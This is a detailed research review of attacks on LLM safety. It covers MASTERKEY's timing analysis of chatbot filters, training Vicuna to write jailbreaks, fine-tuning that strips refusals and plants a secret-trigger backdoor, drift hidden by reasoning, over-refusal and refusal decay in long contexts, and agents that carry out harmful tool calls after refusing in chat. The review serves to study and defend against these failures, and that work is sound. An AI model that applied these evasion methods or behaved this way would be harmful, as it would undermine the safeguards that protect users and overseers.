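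The overall p-values are simply the means of the eight, and this isn't a valid way to combine them. Averaging the z-scores also lets differences in opposite directions cancel out, such as the 6.02 and −3.81 for two of Bard's keyword conditions. A standard method for independent tests is to add the z-scores and divide by the square root of their number. This gives

$$\frac{-11.70}{\sqrt 8}\approx -4.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-19.62}{\sqrt 8}\approx -6.9$$

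for the harmless-first and keyword tests, both well past ±2. Three of the 24 published scores have the wrong sign for the averages beside them, but correcting those doesn't change the result. The times did differ from the baseline in both tests.

Even a properly calculated p-value of 0.34 wouldn't have shown that the times were equal, because a test can miss a real difference when the measurements are too noisy. The published scores imply about 200 measurements per condition, which would make Bard's times at 200 tokens compatible with anything from 1.2 seconds faster than the baseline to 0.4 seconds slower. To show equality, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the real one is smaller.

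The main conclusion, that nothing blocked these prompts before the model started to write, doesn't depend on equality. A filter that blocked the prompt at once should have produced an apology in roughly 1 second on Bard and under 5 on Bing Chat, but the harmless-first replies at 200 tokens took 10.1 and 21.6 seconds.

There might still have been a filter on the prompts that failed to catch them. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) adds up the delay of a filtered service as

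$$L=T_{\text{pf}}+T_{\text{llm}}+T_{\text{rf}}+2T_{\text{net}}$$

for the prompt filter, the language model, the response filter and the network time of the two filters. It cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various filter models. A fast filter that let a prompt through would disappear in the noise of Bard's times, whose standard deviation at 200 tokens was about four seconds. It would also delay the harmless baseline prompts equally, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it. The yes-or-no test has the same limitation, because a filter that judges meaning could have read the question and found it harmless.

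A more serious difficulty is that a model can stop writing without any filter. If Bard's model simply refused forbidden questions, it would write the harmless answer when that question came first and then decline, taking close to the full time. With the forbidden question first, it might decline and stop. A filter that checks the reply as the model writes it would produce the same pattern. Bard's baseline times are close to 1.0 second plus 0.047 seconds per token, so 1.1 to 1.4 seconds corresponds to no more than about eight tokens, roughly the length of a short refusal.

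The same calculation puts Bing Chat's fixed delay at 6.7 seconds, yet its fast apologies arrived in 4.4 to 4.9 seconds. Stopping the model partway through an answer should only save writing time, so it doesn't seem to explain this gap. Perhaps the service skipped some preparation for these prompts, such as a web search. If so, it may have detected the problem before the model wrote anything.

The keyword test is better evidence of a filter. It is not obvious why a model refusing on its own would write 50 or 100 tokens and then stop at a point that depends on the position of the forbidden word. If nothing had stopped the replies, all four of Bard's times should have been near 10.5 seconds, the time for 200 tokens, but the reply with the word at position 50 took 3.7 seconds. The positions were approximate because chatbots don't count tokens well. When asked for 50 tokens, Bard wrote 68 on average.

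That still doesn't show what kind of filter it was, because a small classifier that reads the reply every few tokens could stop it almost as quickly as a keyword list. Deng and colleagues say both services use keyword matching and semantic analysis, but none of the three controls tests separately for semantic analysis.

They then revised an existing jailbreak so that the chatbot would disguise its output, which let the output escape keyword matching. The prompt worked on all four chatbots. This result fits their theory, but again other explanations fit too. Wei and colleagues had found that encoding a request and its reply can get past a model's own refusals, so the disguise may have worked on the model as well as on the filter.

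### Training a model to write jailbreaks

A single working prompt is of limited use because a provider can block it. For MASTERKEY's second part, Deng and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna to turn an existing jailbreak into new ones. They treated this as text-style transfer, in which a model rewords a text while keeping its meaning. The training had three stages.

First, they built a dataset from the 85 prompts and their own disguised-output prompt. They replaced names such as "ChatGPT" with neutral terms so that the prompts would apply to any chatbot, and had ChatGPT write variants. Rewording a jailbreak is difficult for a language model because the model may start to follow the instructions in the text instead of rewording them.

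The second stage trained Vicuna on this dataset in two ways. In continued pretraining, Vicuna learned to predict the next piece of text in jailbreak prompts, as it had earlier with ordinary text. In task tuning, it learned from pairs that used an original prompt as the input and ChatGPT's rewording as the desired output. After this stage, the model could reword a jailbreak, but its training data did not record which rewordings worked.

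Reward-ranked fine-tuning, the last stage, supplied that information. The researchers tried reworded prompts on real chatbots and gave each one a point for every target it broke:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the prompt jailbreaks target $i$ and 0 if it fails. A prompt that works on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but fails on Bard and Bing Chat gets 2 out of 4. The researchers then trained Vicuna further on rewordings that had scored well and others that had scored badly. The reward is higher for prompts that work on more targets, as the researchers intended. But a success on GPT-3.5 counts as much as one on Bard, so breaking a difficult target brings no extra reward.

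Deng and colleagues describe this stage as a use of RLHF, though the reward comes from counting jailbreaks rather than from people's preferences. It needs only black-box access, since the training signal is whether each attempt succeeded. Training takes eight A100 chips and many queries to chatbots, but afterwards the model can write a new prompt in a single pass, whereas AutoDAN runs a new search for every request.

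### Success by query and by prompt

Deng and colleagues use two measures of success. The query success rate, $Q$, is the usual attack success rate, and the prompt success rate, $J$, is the share of generated prompts that work at least once:

$$Q=\frac{\text{successful queries}}{\text{all queries}},\qquad J=\frac{\text{prompts with at least one success}}{\text{all generated prompts}}$$

Ten prompts, each tried on 20 questions, make 200 queries. If one prompt works on all 20 questions and the others never work, 20 queries succeed, so $Q$ and $J$ are both 10%. If every prompt works on two questions, $Q$ is still 10%, but $J$ is 100%. More attempts per prompt also make a high $J$ easier to reach, because each attempt is another chance of a first success.

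The main test compared MASTERKEY with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, none of which had the special training. Each model wrote ten variants of each of 85 jailbreaks, giving 850 prompts per model. Testing every prompt with 20 questions on four targets took 272,000 queries. The table gives the query success rate for each target, averaged over the four categories of question, with the original prompts for comparison.

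| Source of the prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Bing Chat | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 21.1% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Vicuna, untrained | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.6% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 32.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| MASTERKEY | 43.7% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.6% | 21.6% |

The paper highlights an average success rate of 21.58% for MASTERKEY, compared with 7.33% for existing prompts. MASTERKEY's average combines about 44% on GPT-3.5 with about 14% on each of the other three chatbots, so GPT-3.5 alone contributes half of it. The 14% is a better guide to how MASTERKEY performs on a harder target.

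Relative to the original prompts, MASTERKEY's gain was greatest on Bard and Bing Chat. It raised the success rate from 0.4% to 14.5% on Bard and from 0.6% to 13.6% on Bing Chat, while roughly doubling it on both of OpenAI's chatbots. Deng and colleagues believed that these were the first successful jailbreaks of Bard and Bing Chat, even though their own study of existing prompts had recorded a few dozen successes.

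The prompt success rate was 26.05%, so about three-quarters of the generated prompts never worked. If this rate and the 21.58% query success rate cover the same queries, and each prompt was tried equally often, the prompts that worked at all succeeded on about 83% of their attempts (21.58 / 26.05). This agrees with Deng and colleagues' view that a small number of very effective prompts produced most of the successes. An attacker could therefore generate a large batch, test it once and keep the few prompts that work.

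Untrained Vicuna did worse than reusing the original prompts. It tended to carry out the instructions in a jailbreak instead of rewording them. In one case, it printed the placeholder for the user's question. The three stages of training raised the mean success rate of Vicuna's prompts from 1.4% to 21.6%.

### Where the gain came from

It is less clear which part of MASTERKEY explains its success on Bard and Bing Chat. Its training data included the disguised-output prompt, which already worked on both. The rival generators had only the 85 older jailbreaks to reword, and those almost never worked on either chatbot. MASTERKEY's advantage there may therefore come largely from a hand-designed evasion, much as AutoDAN depended heavily on the handwritten DAN prompt. A fairer test would have had GPT-4 write variants of the disguised-output prompt too.

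This problem affects the comparison on OpenAI's chatbots less, because the older prompts already worked there to some extent. GPT-4's rewordings raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 21.1% to 32.7% without any feedback about what worked, and MASTERKEY reached 43.7%. Asking a strong model for paraphrases was therefore enough to get about half of MASTERKEY's gain on that target. The 85 test jailbreaks also appear to be the ones used for training, so the results don't show how well MASTERKEY would reword a jailbreak outside its training data.

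Deng and colleagues tested the training stages by removing each one. The full version did best, followed by the version without the reward stage and then the version without fine-tuning. This supports their claim that both kinds of training help. It doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because they didn't test a version trained without the disguised-output prompt.

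The researchers also tried the prompts on Baidu's Ernie. Ernie suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts, so they kept the test small, translating 20 of MASTERKEY's prompts into simplified Chinese and combining them with the 20 questions. The average success rate was 6.45%. Ernie had enforced its rules when asked such questions directly, so the prompts evidently had some effect on another company's chatbot in another language. But the researchers didn't test translations of the original 85 prompts, so it's unclear whether MASTERKEY's versions did any better.

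### Timing as a side channel since 2023

The inferred filters and success rates do not describe any current service, because Google has replaced Bard with Gemini, Microsoft has replaced Bing Chat with Copilot, and ChatGPT no longer runs on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Researchers still study response time, though mostly for a different purpose. Security researchers call it a side channel, meaning a source of information that a system leaks through its physical behaviour rather than its output.

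Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, draw the same comparison with blind SQL injection. Their attacker wants to learn about someone else's conversation with a chatbot. The traffic is encrypted, but anyone who can observe it, such as an internet provider, can see when each piece of the reply arrives. On open-source systems, Carlini and Nasr could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language.

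Carlini and Nasr's method works because the time per token varies. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and the process restarts from there. Predictable text therefore comes out faster than surprising text. Carlini and Nasr limited replies to 150 tokens to make sure they were measuring this effect and not reply length.

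On any service that works this way, the time per token $b$ in the formula $T\approx a+bn$ would depend on what the model is writing, which complicates MASTERKEY's method. A 200-token reply made of stock phrases could arrive well before a 200-token poem, and an attacker might mistake the difference for an early cut-off. Researchers could reduce the problem by using baseline texts about as predictable as the test replies.

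Length still reveals a lot. *Time Will Tell* (2024) infers the number of tokens in a reply from the total response time, then uses that number to infer the target language of a translation or the result of a classification. *Whisper Leak* (2025) identifies the topic of a prompt from the sequence of packet sizes and gaps in encrypted traffic, even with providers that send tokens in groups.

The study closest to MASTERKEY's question is *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether refusals can be inferred from timing alone. The attacker rents one GPU in a server while someone else's language model runs on another. The two GPUs share the server's main memory, so the attacker's memory reads slow down slightly while the model is writing. The length of each slowdown shows how long the model wrote,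 and the attacker guesses that short replies are refusals.

This worked well on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, was 0.955 over 44 prompts, where guessing would give 0.5. With the 14-billion-parameter version it was 0.65 and 0.82 on two runs, and a third run failed because the attacker couldn't tell where one reply ended and the next began. The method was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral-7B there was little to detect, because the model refused only two of 22 forbidden prompts and answered the rest at full length.

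Song and colleagues used no filters in these tests. Where their method worked, the short reply times came from the models' own refusals, so a quick refusal is not enough to show that a filter exists. This also applies to the replies from Bard and Bing Chat when the forbidden question came first.

Someone who runs the whole system can tell directly whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. The filter replaced the reply with a fixed sentence, so they could recognise its refusals exactly. In tests with two open models and encoded harmful requests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts and the models refused another 34 to 44, but a user would have seen only the total.

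Researchers working from the outside have to combine several clues to tell a filter block from a model refusal. Zhang and colleagues report that Hackett and Garraghan did this in 2026 with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect), using timing, the web server's status codes and the style of the wording. MASTERKEY had to rely mainly on timing because refusals from Bard and Bing Chat were so uninformative, but small differences between two kinds of apology might have helped to identify which component produced each one.

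Providers can also make timing less informative. *Mirage* (2026) addresses a leak from caches, which store the model's earlier work on the beginning of a prompt. If another user has recently sent the same beginning, the reply starts sooner, and an attacker can use this to learn what the other user wrote. *Mirage* keeps the cache but delays the reply as if the model had redone the work. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) cautions that hiding one feature of the traffic isn't enough, because attackers combine packet sizes, timing, bursts and rates.

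A chatbot could similarly hide its cut-offs by delaying each refusal for as long as a full answer would have taken. At the speeds Deng and colleagues measured for 200 tokens, users would have waited about ten seconds for a refusal from Bard and twenty for one from Bing Chat.

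## How alignment drift weakens refusals

AutoDAN and MASTERKEY change the prompt without changing the target model. Refusals can also weaken in other ways, and researchers often call this "alignment drift". The term has at least three meanings, which are easy to confuse because in each case a model answers a request it would otherwise have refused.

The probability of a reply $r$ depends on the request $x$, the earlier text in the context $c$, and the model's weights $\theta$:

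$$P(r\mid c,x;\theta)$$

Most researchers use "drift" for a change in the weights $\theta$, which happens when someone trains a model further after its safety training. Others mean a change in behaviour as the context $c$ grows during a long session. The weights stay the same, so the effect disappears when a new session starts. *TRACE* (Das, Jain and Chadha, 2025) uses the term more broadly. In its TraceAlign framework, an unchanged model drifts whenever an adversarial prompt gets it to produce unsafe text.

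### What a few training examples can undo

Companies often adapt a general model to their work by fine-tuning it on examples of the replies they want. They can do this with an open model on their own computers, or upload the examples to a provider that keeps the weights private. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested the first method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and the second on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xiangyu Qi also led the later study of shallow alignment.

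The researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share of replies that got a 5. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
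| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful (highest result) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and removed most of its refusals. The examples didn't overlap with the test instructions, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general, not just to repeat ten answers.

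Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and a company might use such data without intending to weaken refusals. The damage was smaller but still large enough to matter, and it varied by category. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, so an average across categories could hide a serious loss in one of them.

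The training objective helps to explain why harmless data can do this. For example requests $u_i$ with system prompts $s_i$ and desired answers $a_i$, fine-tuning looks for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log P(a_i\mid s_i,u_i;\theta+\Delta\theta)$$

If the data contains no refusals, nothing in this sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. A change that makes helpful answers a little more likely counts as an improvement, even if it also makes the model answer harmful requests. Shallow alignment probably adds to the problem, because training that favours responses that begin by agreeing to the request acts on the same few tokens that safety training changed most.

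Qi and colleagues also tried several safeguards. OpenAI's check on uploaded data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. GPT-4, used as a filter, flagged all of them but none of the ten obedience examples. Mixing refusals into the training data worked better. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 91.8% to 23.0%. With Alpaca, 500 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%. No mixture brought a model back to its starting rate.

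Testing a model after fine-tuning can miss harmful behavior that an attacker has deliberately hidden. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful instructions only when a secret phrase was present. It gave harmful replies to 4.2% of the test instructions without the phrase and 63.3% with it.

These figures describe a service and two models from 2023. The researchers told OpenAI about the problem before publishing. Later studies have found similar damage in newer open models.

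### Forgetting refusals and relearning harm

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attempts to explain this damage. In the experiments it presents, researchers took a version of Llama-2 7B without safety training and used 1,000 examples to teach it to refuse. They then fine-tuned it on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in.

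As the harmful share rose, so did the model's loss on the refusals it had originally learned. It was forgetting them, in the sense that they had become less probable. In a related experiment, fine-tuning on harmful examples also reduced the loss on harmful answers, including ones the model had never seen. Huang and colleagues call this a "revitalization" of harmful knowledge. Forgetting alone wouldn't necessarily make a model dangerous, since it could stop refusing and write nonsense. The model also has to assign more probability to real answers, and pretraining has taught it much of what it needs to do that.

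The survey traces the forgetting to "hidden embedding drift". To measure it, the researchers run the refusal examples through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the activations. If $h_0(x)$ is the activation for an example before fine-tuning and $h_1(x)$ the activation afterwards, the drift is the distance between them:

$$d(x)=\lVert h_1(x)-h_0(x)\rVert_2$$

An activation that moved from (1, 2) to (4, 6) would have drifted by a distance of 5. As the share of harmful data rose, both the drift and the share of harmful replies grew, so Huang and colleagues consider the drift a plausible cause of those replies. A defence called Vaccine changes the original safety training to make the activations harder to move.

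This is a correlation, though, and distance does not show which way an activation moved. A move at right angles to the refusal direction might leave refusals intact. The activations of a comparison model that had never learned to refuse also drifted, though less, so drift can occur in a model without safety training.

The content of harmless fine-tuning data also affects how much it weakens refusals. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that models became substantially more susceptible to jailbreaks when the fine-tuning data was similar to the original safety training data, even if the new data was entirely benign. One possible reason is that similar data produces similar activations, so training on it changes the parts of the model that handle refusals.

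### Restricting what fine-tuning can change

Two recent remedies let a model learn a new task but limit changes that might affect its refusals. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, build on LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Their version, AlignGuard-LoRA, splits the added weights $\Delta W$ into a part that is likely to affect safety and a part for the new task:

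$$\Delta W=P\,\Delta W+(I-P)\,\Delta W$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the directions in which a small weight change has a large effect on the loss. Training penalises movement in those directions in proportion to their sensitivity. If one direction has a sensitivity of 9 and another a sensitivity of 1, the same change is penalised nine times as heavily in the first. A further penalty keeps the two parts from overlapping.

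The method's weak point is how it finds the sensitive directions. Das and colleagues calculate sensitivity from the loss on the new task, which shows where the weights matter for that task, not for refusing. They report that in a separate check, even small changes along these directions reduced refusals considerably. That supports the choice for the models they tested, but it isn't clear why directions that are sensitive for a new task should, in general, also be sensitive for refusing.

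To measure the results, the researchers built DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line requests. They claim their method causes up to 50% less drift than ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss on the new task. The 50% figure is a best case, and the one-line requests are much simpler than the prompts AutoDAN produces.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a remedy has to restrict both weights and activations. A layer multiplies its input activations $h$ by its weights $W$ and applies a function $f$ to the result. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$ and the input by $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

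$$\Delta y\approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\left(W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0\right)$$

where $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the original values and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 2 and an input of 3, and $f$ changes nothing, so the output is 6. Keeping the weight at 2 doesn't protect the output if the input rises to 4, because the output becomes 8. Keeping the input at 3 doesn't protect it if the weight rises to 3, because the output becomes 9.

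The formula treats changes in weights and activations as independent, but for the same prompt, a layer's input can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed. Freezing every weight would therefore freeze the activations too. The argument for restricting both is that the method restricts only one weight matrix in each layer it is applied to, so other weights can still change that matrix's input.

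Peng and colleagues restrict changes to the chosen matrices so that the matrices' outputs on a set of harmful prompts stay almost the same. They also train a second network to break the activations into more interpretable features, identify 100 that are linked to refusals, and penalise changes in those features. They fine-tuned four open models on film reviews, news classification and school mathematics, then used a classifier to count unsafe replies to harmful prompts. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

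| Model | Unsafe replies, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe replies, best earlier remedy | Unsafe replies, both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 19.7% | 10.1% |

Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, while most earlier remedies reduced it considerably. The main comparison omits the models' results from before fine-tuning, so the first column doesn't measure how much damage fine-tuning did.

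Testing each restriction separately only partly supports combining them. On Mistral-7B, restricting the weights alone gave 19.3% unsafe replies on average, compared with 23.8% for both restrictions together. But the combination was more accurate on the new tasks, at 86.2% compared with 82.2%.

The results also seem to clash with the survey's. In Peng and colleagues' main test, Llama-2 gave 59.9% unsafe replies after ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on the same kind of data barely changed the share of unsafe replies. The training settings probably explain much of the gap. The survey's experiments updated only a small set of added weights, and the researchers chose a gentle setting partly because it kept harmful replies low. Peng and colleagues updated the whole model and used more examples. The risk from harmless data depends on the training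 conditions, so a figure for "benign fine-tuning" is hard to interpret without knowing the method.

Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data make the remedy less effective, but it still helps. With 5% harmful examples among the film reviews, Llama-2 gave 72.7% unsafe replies after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.5% with both restrictions. With 50%, the figures were 82.0% and 30.8%. Peng and colleagues mainly used plainly worded harmful requests and say that resistance to advanced jailbreaks still needs testing.

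Both remedies work only if whoever trains the model uses them. A provider could build them into its fine-tuning service, but someone who downloads an open model to remove its refusals can leave them out.

### How small a change can a test detect?

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a fall in refusals between two tests may be due to chance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks a model the same questions before and after a change. He also samples every model twice to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.

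From the variation in the results, he calculates the smallest drift that a test would detect 80% of the time:

$$D_{\min}=2.8\times \mathrm{SE}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The 2.8 is 1.96 (for a two-sided test at the 5% level) plus 0.84 (for an 80% chance of detection). The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. Kaplan's test of refusals used 35 requests from HarmBench, and the smallest drift it could detect was between 11 and 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. If 35 requests are enough to detect a drift of 20 points, detecting a drift of 10 points would take about 140 requests.

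Kaplan then caused drift deliberately by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Even training on correct answers alone seemed to weaken refusals. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points when it answered without reasoning first. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory. The drop for Llama is also about the smallest his test could reliably detect. Still, the results agree with what Qi and colleagues found in 2023.

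Reasoning hid much of the drift. With reasoning on, Qwen trained on medical answers that were three-quarters harmful behaved almost exactly like the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it was 30 points less likely to turn down resources or powers it didn't need. Replies to harmful requests followed the same pattern. A judge model that scored them from 1 to 7 found no difference between the two versions with reasoning on, but scored the version trained on harmful answers 1.43 points lower with it off. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change in how readily the model accepted resources it didn't need.

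An operator who switches off reasoning to save money could therefore expose behaviour that the safety tests missed, so Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. He suggests that reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training, or that fine-tuning on plain questions and answers mainly changes how the model behaves when it answers directly. His study covers two small open models, so it's uncertain how far the effect extends to larger ones.

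Kaplan also measured the models' activations, using published code that tracks traits such as power-seeking. The measurements rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data, even where the answers with reasoning on did not change. But training on correct medical advice had already raised Qwen's power-seeking measurement by about twice as much as the harmful advice then added, without making its answers more power-seeking. This is good evidence for treating activation drift with caution. Drift shows that training has changed a model, but only a comparison with harmless training can show whether the change is dangerous.

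### Refusals in long contexts

A model's refusals can also change while its weights stay fixed, which Crescendo and similar attacks exploit. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether context length alone affects refusals. They added up to 200,000 tokens of related or unrelated text to the context in AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful and harmless tasks to carry out with simulated tools.

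With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but the results section says it only halved, which would leave it near 40%. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and did not fall as the text grew longer.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but this didn't make it more dangerous in this test. Its scores on harmless tasks also fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it had apparently stopped being able to do the work. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become safer. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to the feared pattern. Up to 50,000 tokens,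 it refused slightly less and completed more of the harmful tasks, but its refusals rose sharply as the text approached the model's limit.

A block of random tokens is also a poor imitation of a session. When the researchers put the text before the task, where the history of earlier work would be, the two models they compared lost their abilities more slowly. The researchers accessed some models through an intermediary service whose filters may have affected the results.

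In a closer imitation, Kaplan preceded each question with 100 medical exchanges written as if Qwen had given the answers itself. Making all those answers harmful had no measurable effect on the model's behaviour, except that it more often reasoned until it ran out of tokens. It left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered this way, compared with none after correct examples.

That result is less reassuring than it looks because Kaplan ran the test with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden most of the drift from fine-tuning. Repeating the test with reasoning off would show whether the examples had any effect.

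### Drift without any change in the model

TraceAlign starts from the idea that unsafe answers come from text the model memorised in pretraining, which safety training covered up without removing. To test for this, Das and colleagues search an index of unsafe training documents for exact matches to passages in a model's output. They give each matching passage a "Belief Conflict Index" based on how common its tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are in the training data:

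$$\mathrm{BCI}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_{\text{train}}(t_j)$$

The index measures how rare and how long a passage is, not whether it conflicts with anything, despite its name. Ten fairly ordinary tokens that each make up 1% of the training text would score 46, and TraceAlign's filter refuses at 20. Almost any matching sentence would exceed that threshold, so recognising harm depends mostly on how well the indexed documents were chosen. An answer that paraphrased a document instead of copying it would presumably escape the filter.

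Das and colleagues wrote 5,200 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, cybercrime and fraud. They report that 41.8% of these succeeded against the open model OLMo-2 without protection, 14.6% with the filter alone, and 6.2% with the filter, further fine-tuning and a check during text generation. With all three protections, the false-positive rate was 2.7%. The method needs access to the training data, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

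TraceAlign's "drift rate" is very close to an attack success rate. An older model and a newly released one could have the same drift rate even if neither had drifted in the usual sense.

### Does drift explain automated jailbreaks?

Neither AutoDAN nor MASTERKEY alters the model it attacks, so drift in the sense of a change in weights can't explain their success. Llama-2, for example, had the same weights when it refused a plainly worded request as when it answered AutoDAN's version. If drift instead means any failure under an adversarial prompt, then every successful jailbreak is drift by definition, and calling it drift doesn't explain why it worked.

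Vicuna and Guanaco, AutoDAN's easiest targets, are poor examples of lost alignment. Both were fine-tuned from base versions of Llama that hadn't been through safety training. Any refusals came from that fine-tuning, so the models had too little safety training from the start. Drift over a session is a poor fit for AutoDAN and MASTERKEY, because both put the jailbreak into a single prompt. It may be more relevant to multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo and AutoAdv.

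Earlier fine-tuning could make a model easier to attack. AutoDAN searches for prompts that make the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request, and fine-tuning on helpful answers may already have made such an opening more likely. Measuring the size of this effect would require running the same attack on the same model before and after fine-tuning. Studies that mostly use plainly worded requests, such as those by Qi, Peng and Kaplan, can't show how large it is.

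Comparisons of this kind have had mixed results. The survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work by Kumar and colleagues that links greater vulnerability to both fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. *AQUA-LLM* (2025), a study of models that answer cybersecurity questions, found that quantisation without fine-tuning made them easier to attack, but that models that were both fine-tuned and quantised were more robust than those that were only fine-tuned.

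Fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals when designed to do so. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) tested Vicuna-7B on the same malicious questions before and after training it to respond safely, and reports a 96.2% improvement. The model's answers to ordinary questions became shorter. OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 also made a commercial model more resistant, stopping most of the handwritten jailbreaks Shen and colleagues had collected.

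A clean test of AutoDAN would run it on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after fine-tuning on a dataset like Alpaca, with the same requests and the same judge. It would restart the search for the fine-tuned model, since reusing the old prompts would only measure how well they transfer. It would also exclude requests that each model answers without a jailbreak, because the attack didn't cause those answers. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 gave the most harmful kind of reply to 16.1% of plain requests after training on Alpaca.

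## What changes when the target is an agent

AutoDAN and MASTERKEY succeed when they get a model to write something it should refuse. An agent can also do harm by acting, for example by moving money, altering a record or sending out a private file, and apologizing in its final message won't reverse those actions. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text* that developers overwhelmingly train and test refusals on text. Several studies from 2026 find that a model that refuses a request in chat will often still carry it out with a tool.

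### Why a refusal in chat may not carry over

A model calls a tool by writing text. The developer describes each tool in the context, usually in a structured format called a schema, which lists the tool's name, purpose and arguments. If the model's output isn't a call in the expected form, the software treats it as a reply to the user.

When tools are available, the model can begin its output with a tool call instead of a refusal or an agreeing sentence. If safety training mainly affects how chat replies open, as the work on shallow alignment suggests, it may have done little to make the model less likely to open with a call, especially if few of the training examples involved tools. Training a model to use tools also rewards it for writing calls when it sees tool descriptions. In Wei and colleagues' account, the first problem would be mismatched generalisation and the second would be competing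 objectives.

### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. The first prompt in each set is a request in chat, the second is the same request with tools available, and the third adds pressure or jailbreak-style framing to the second. Half of the sets, 384, are harmful, and the rest are harmless. The prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each subject has five tools, such as one that starts a wire transfer or one that changes a student's grade.

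A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke any of 20 fixed rules, for example by leaving a required approval field empty or asking for protected health data. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, depending on the model, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the results.

The study's main measure is conditioned divergence:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that produced an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

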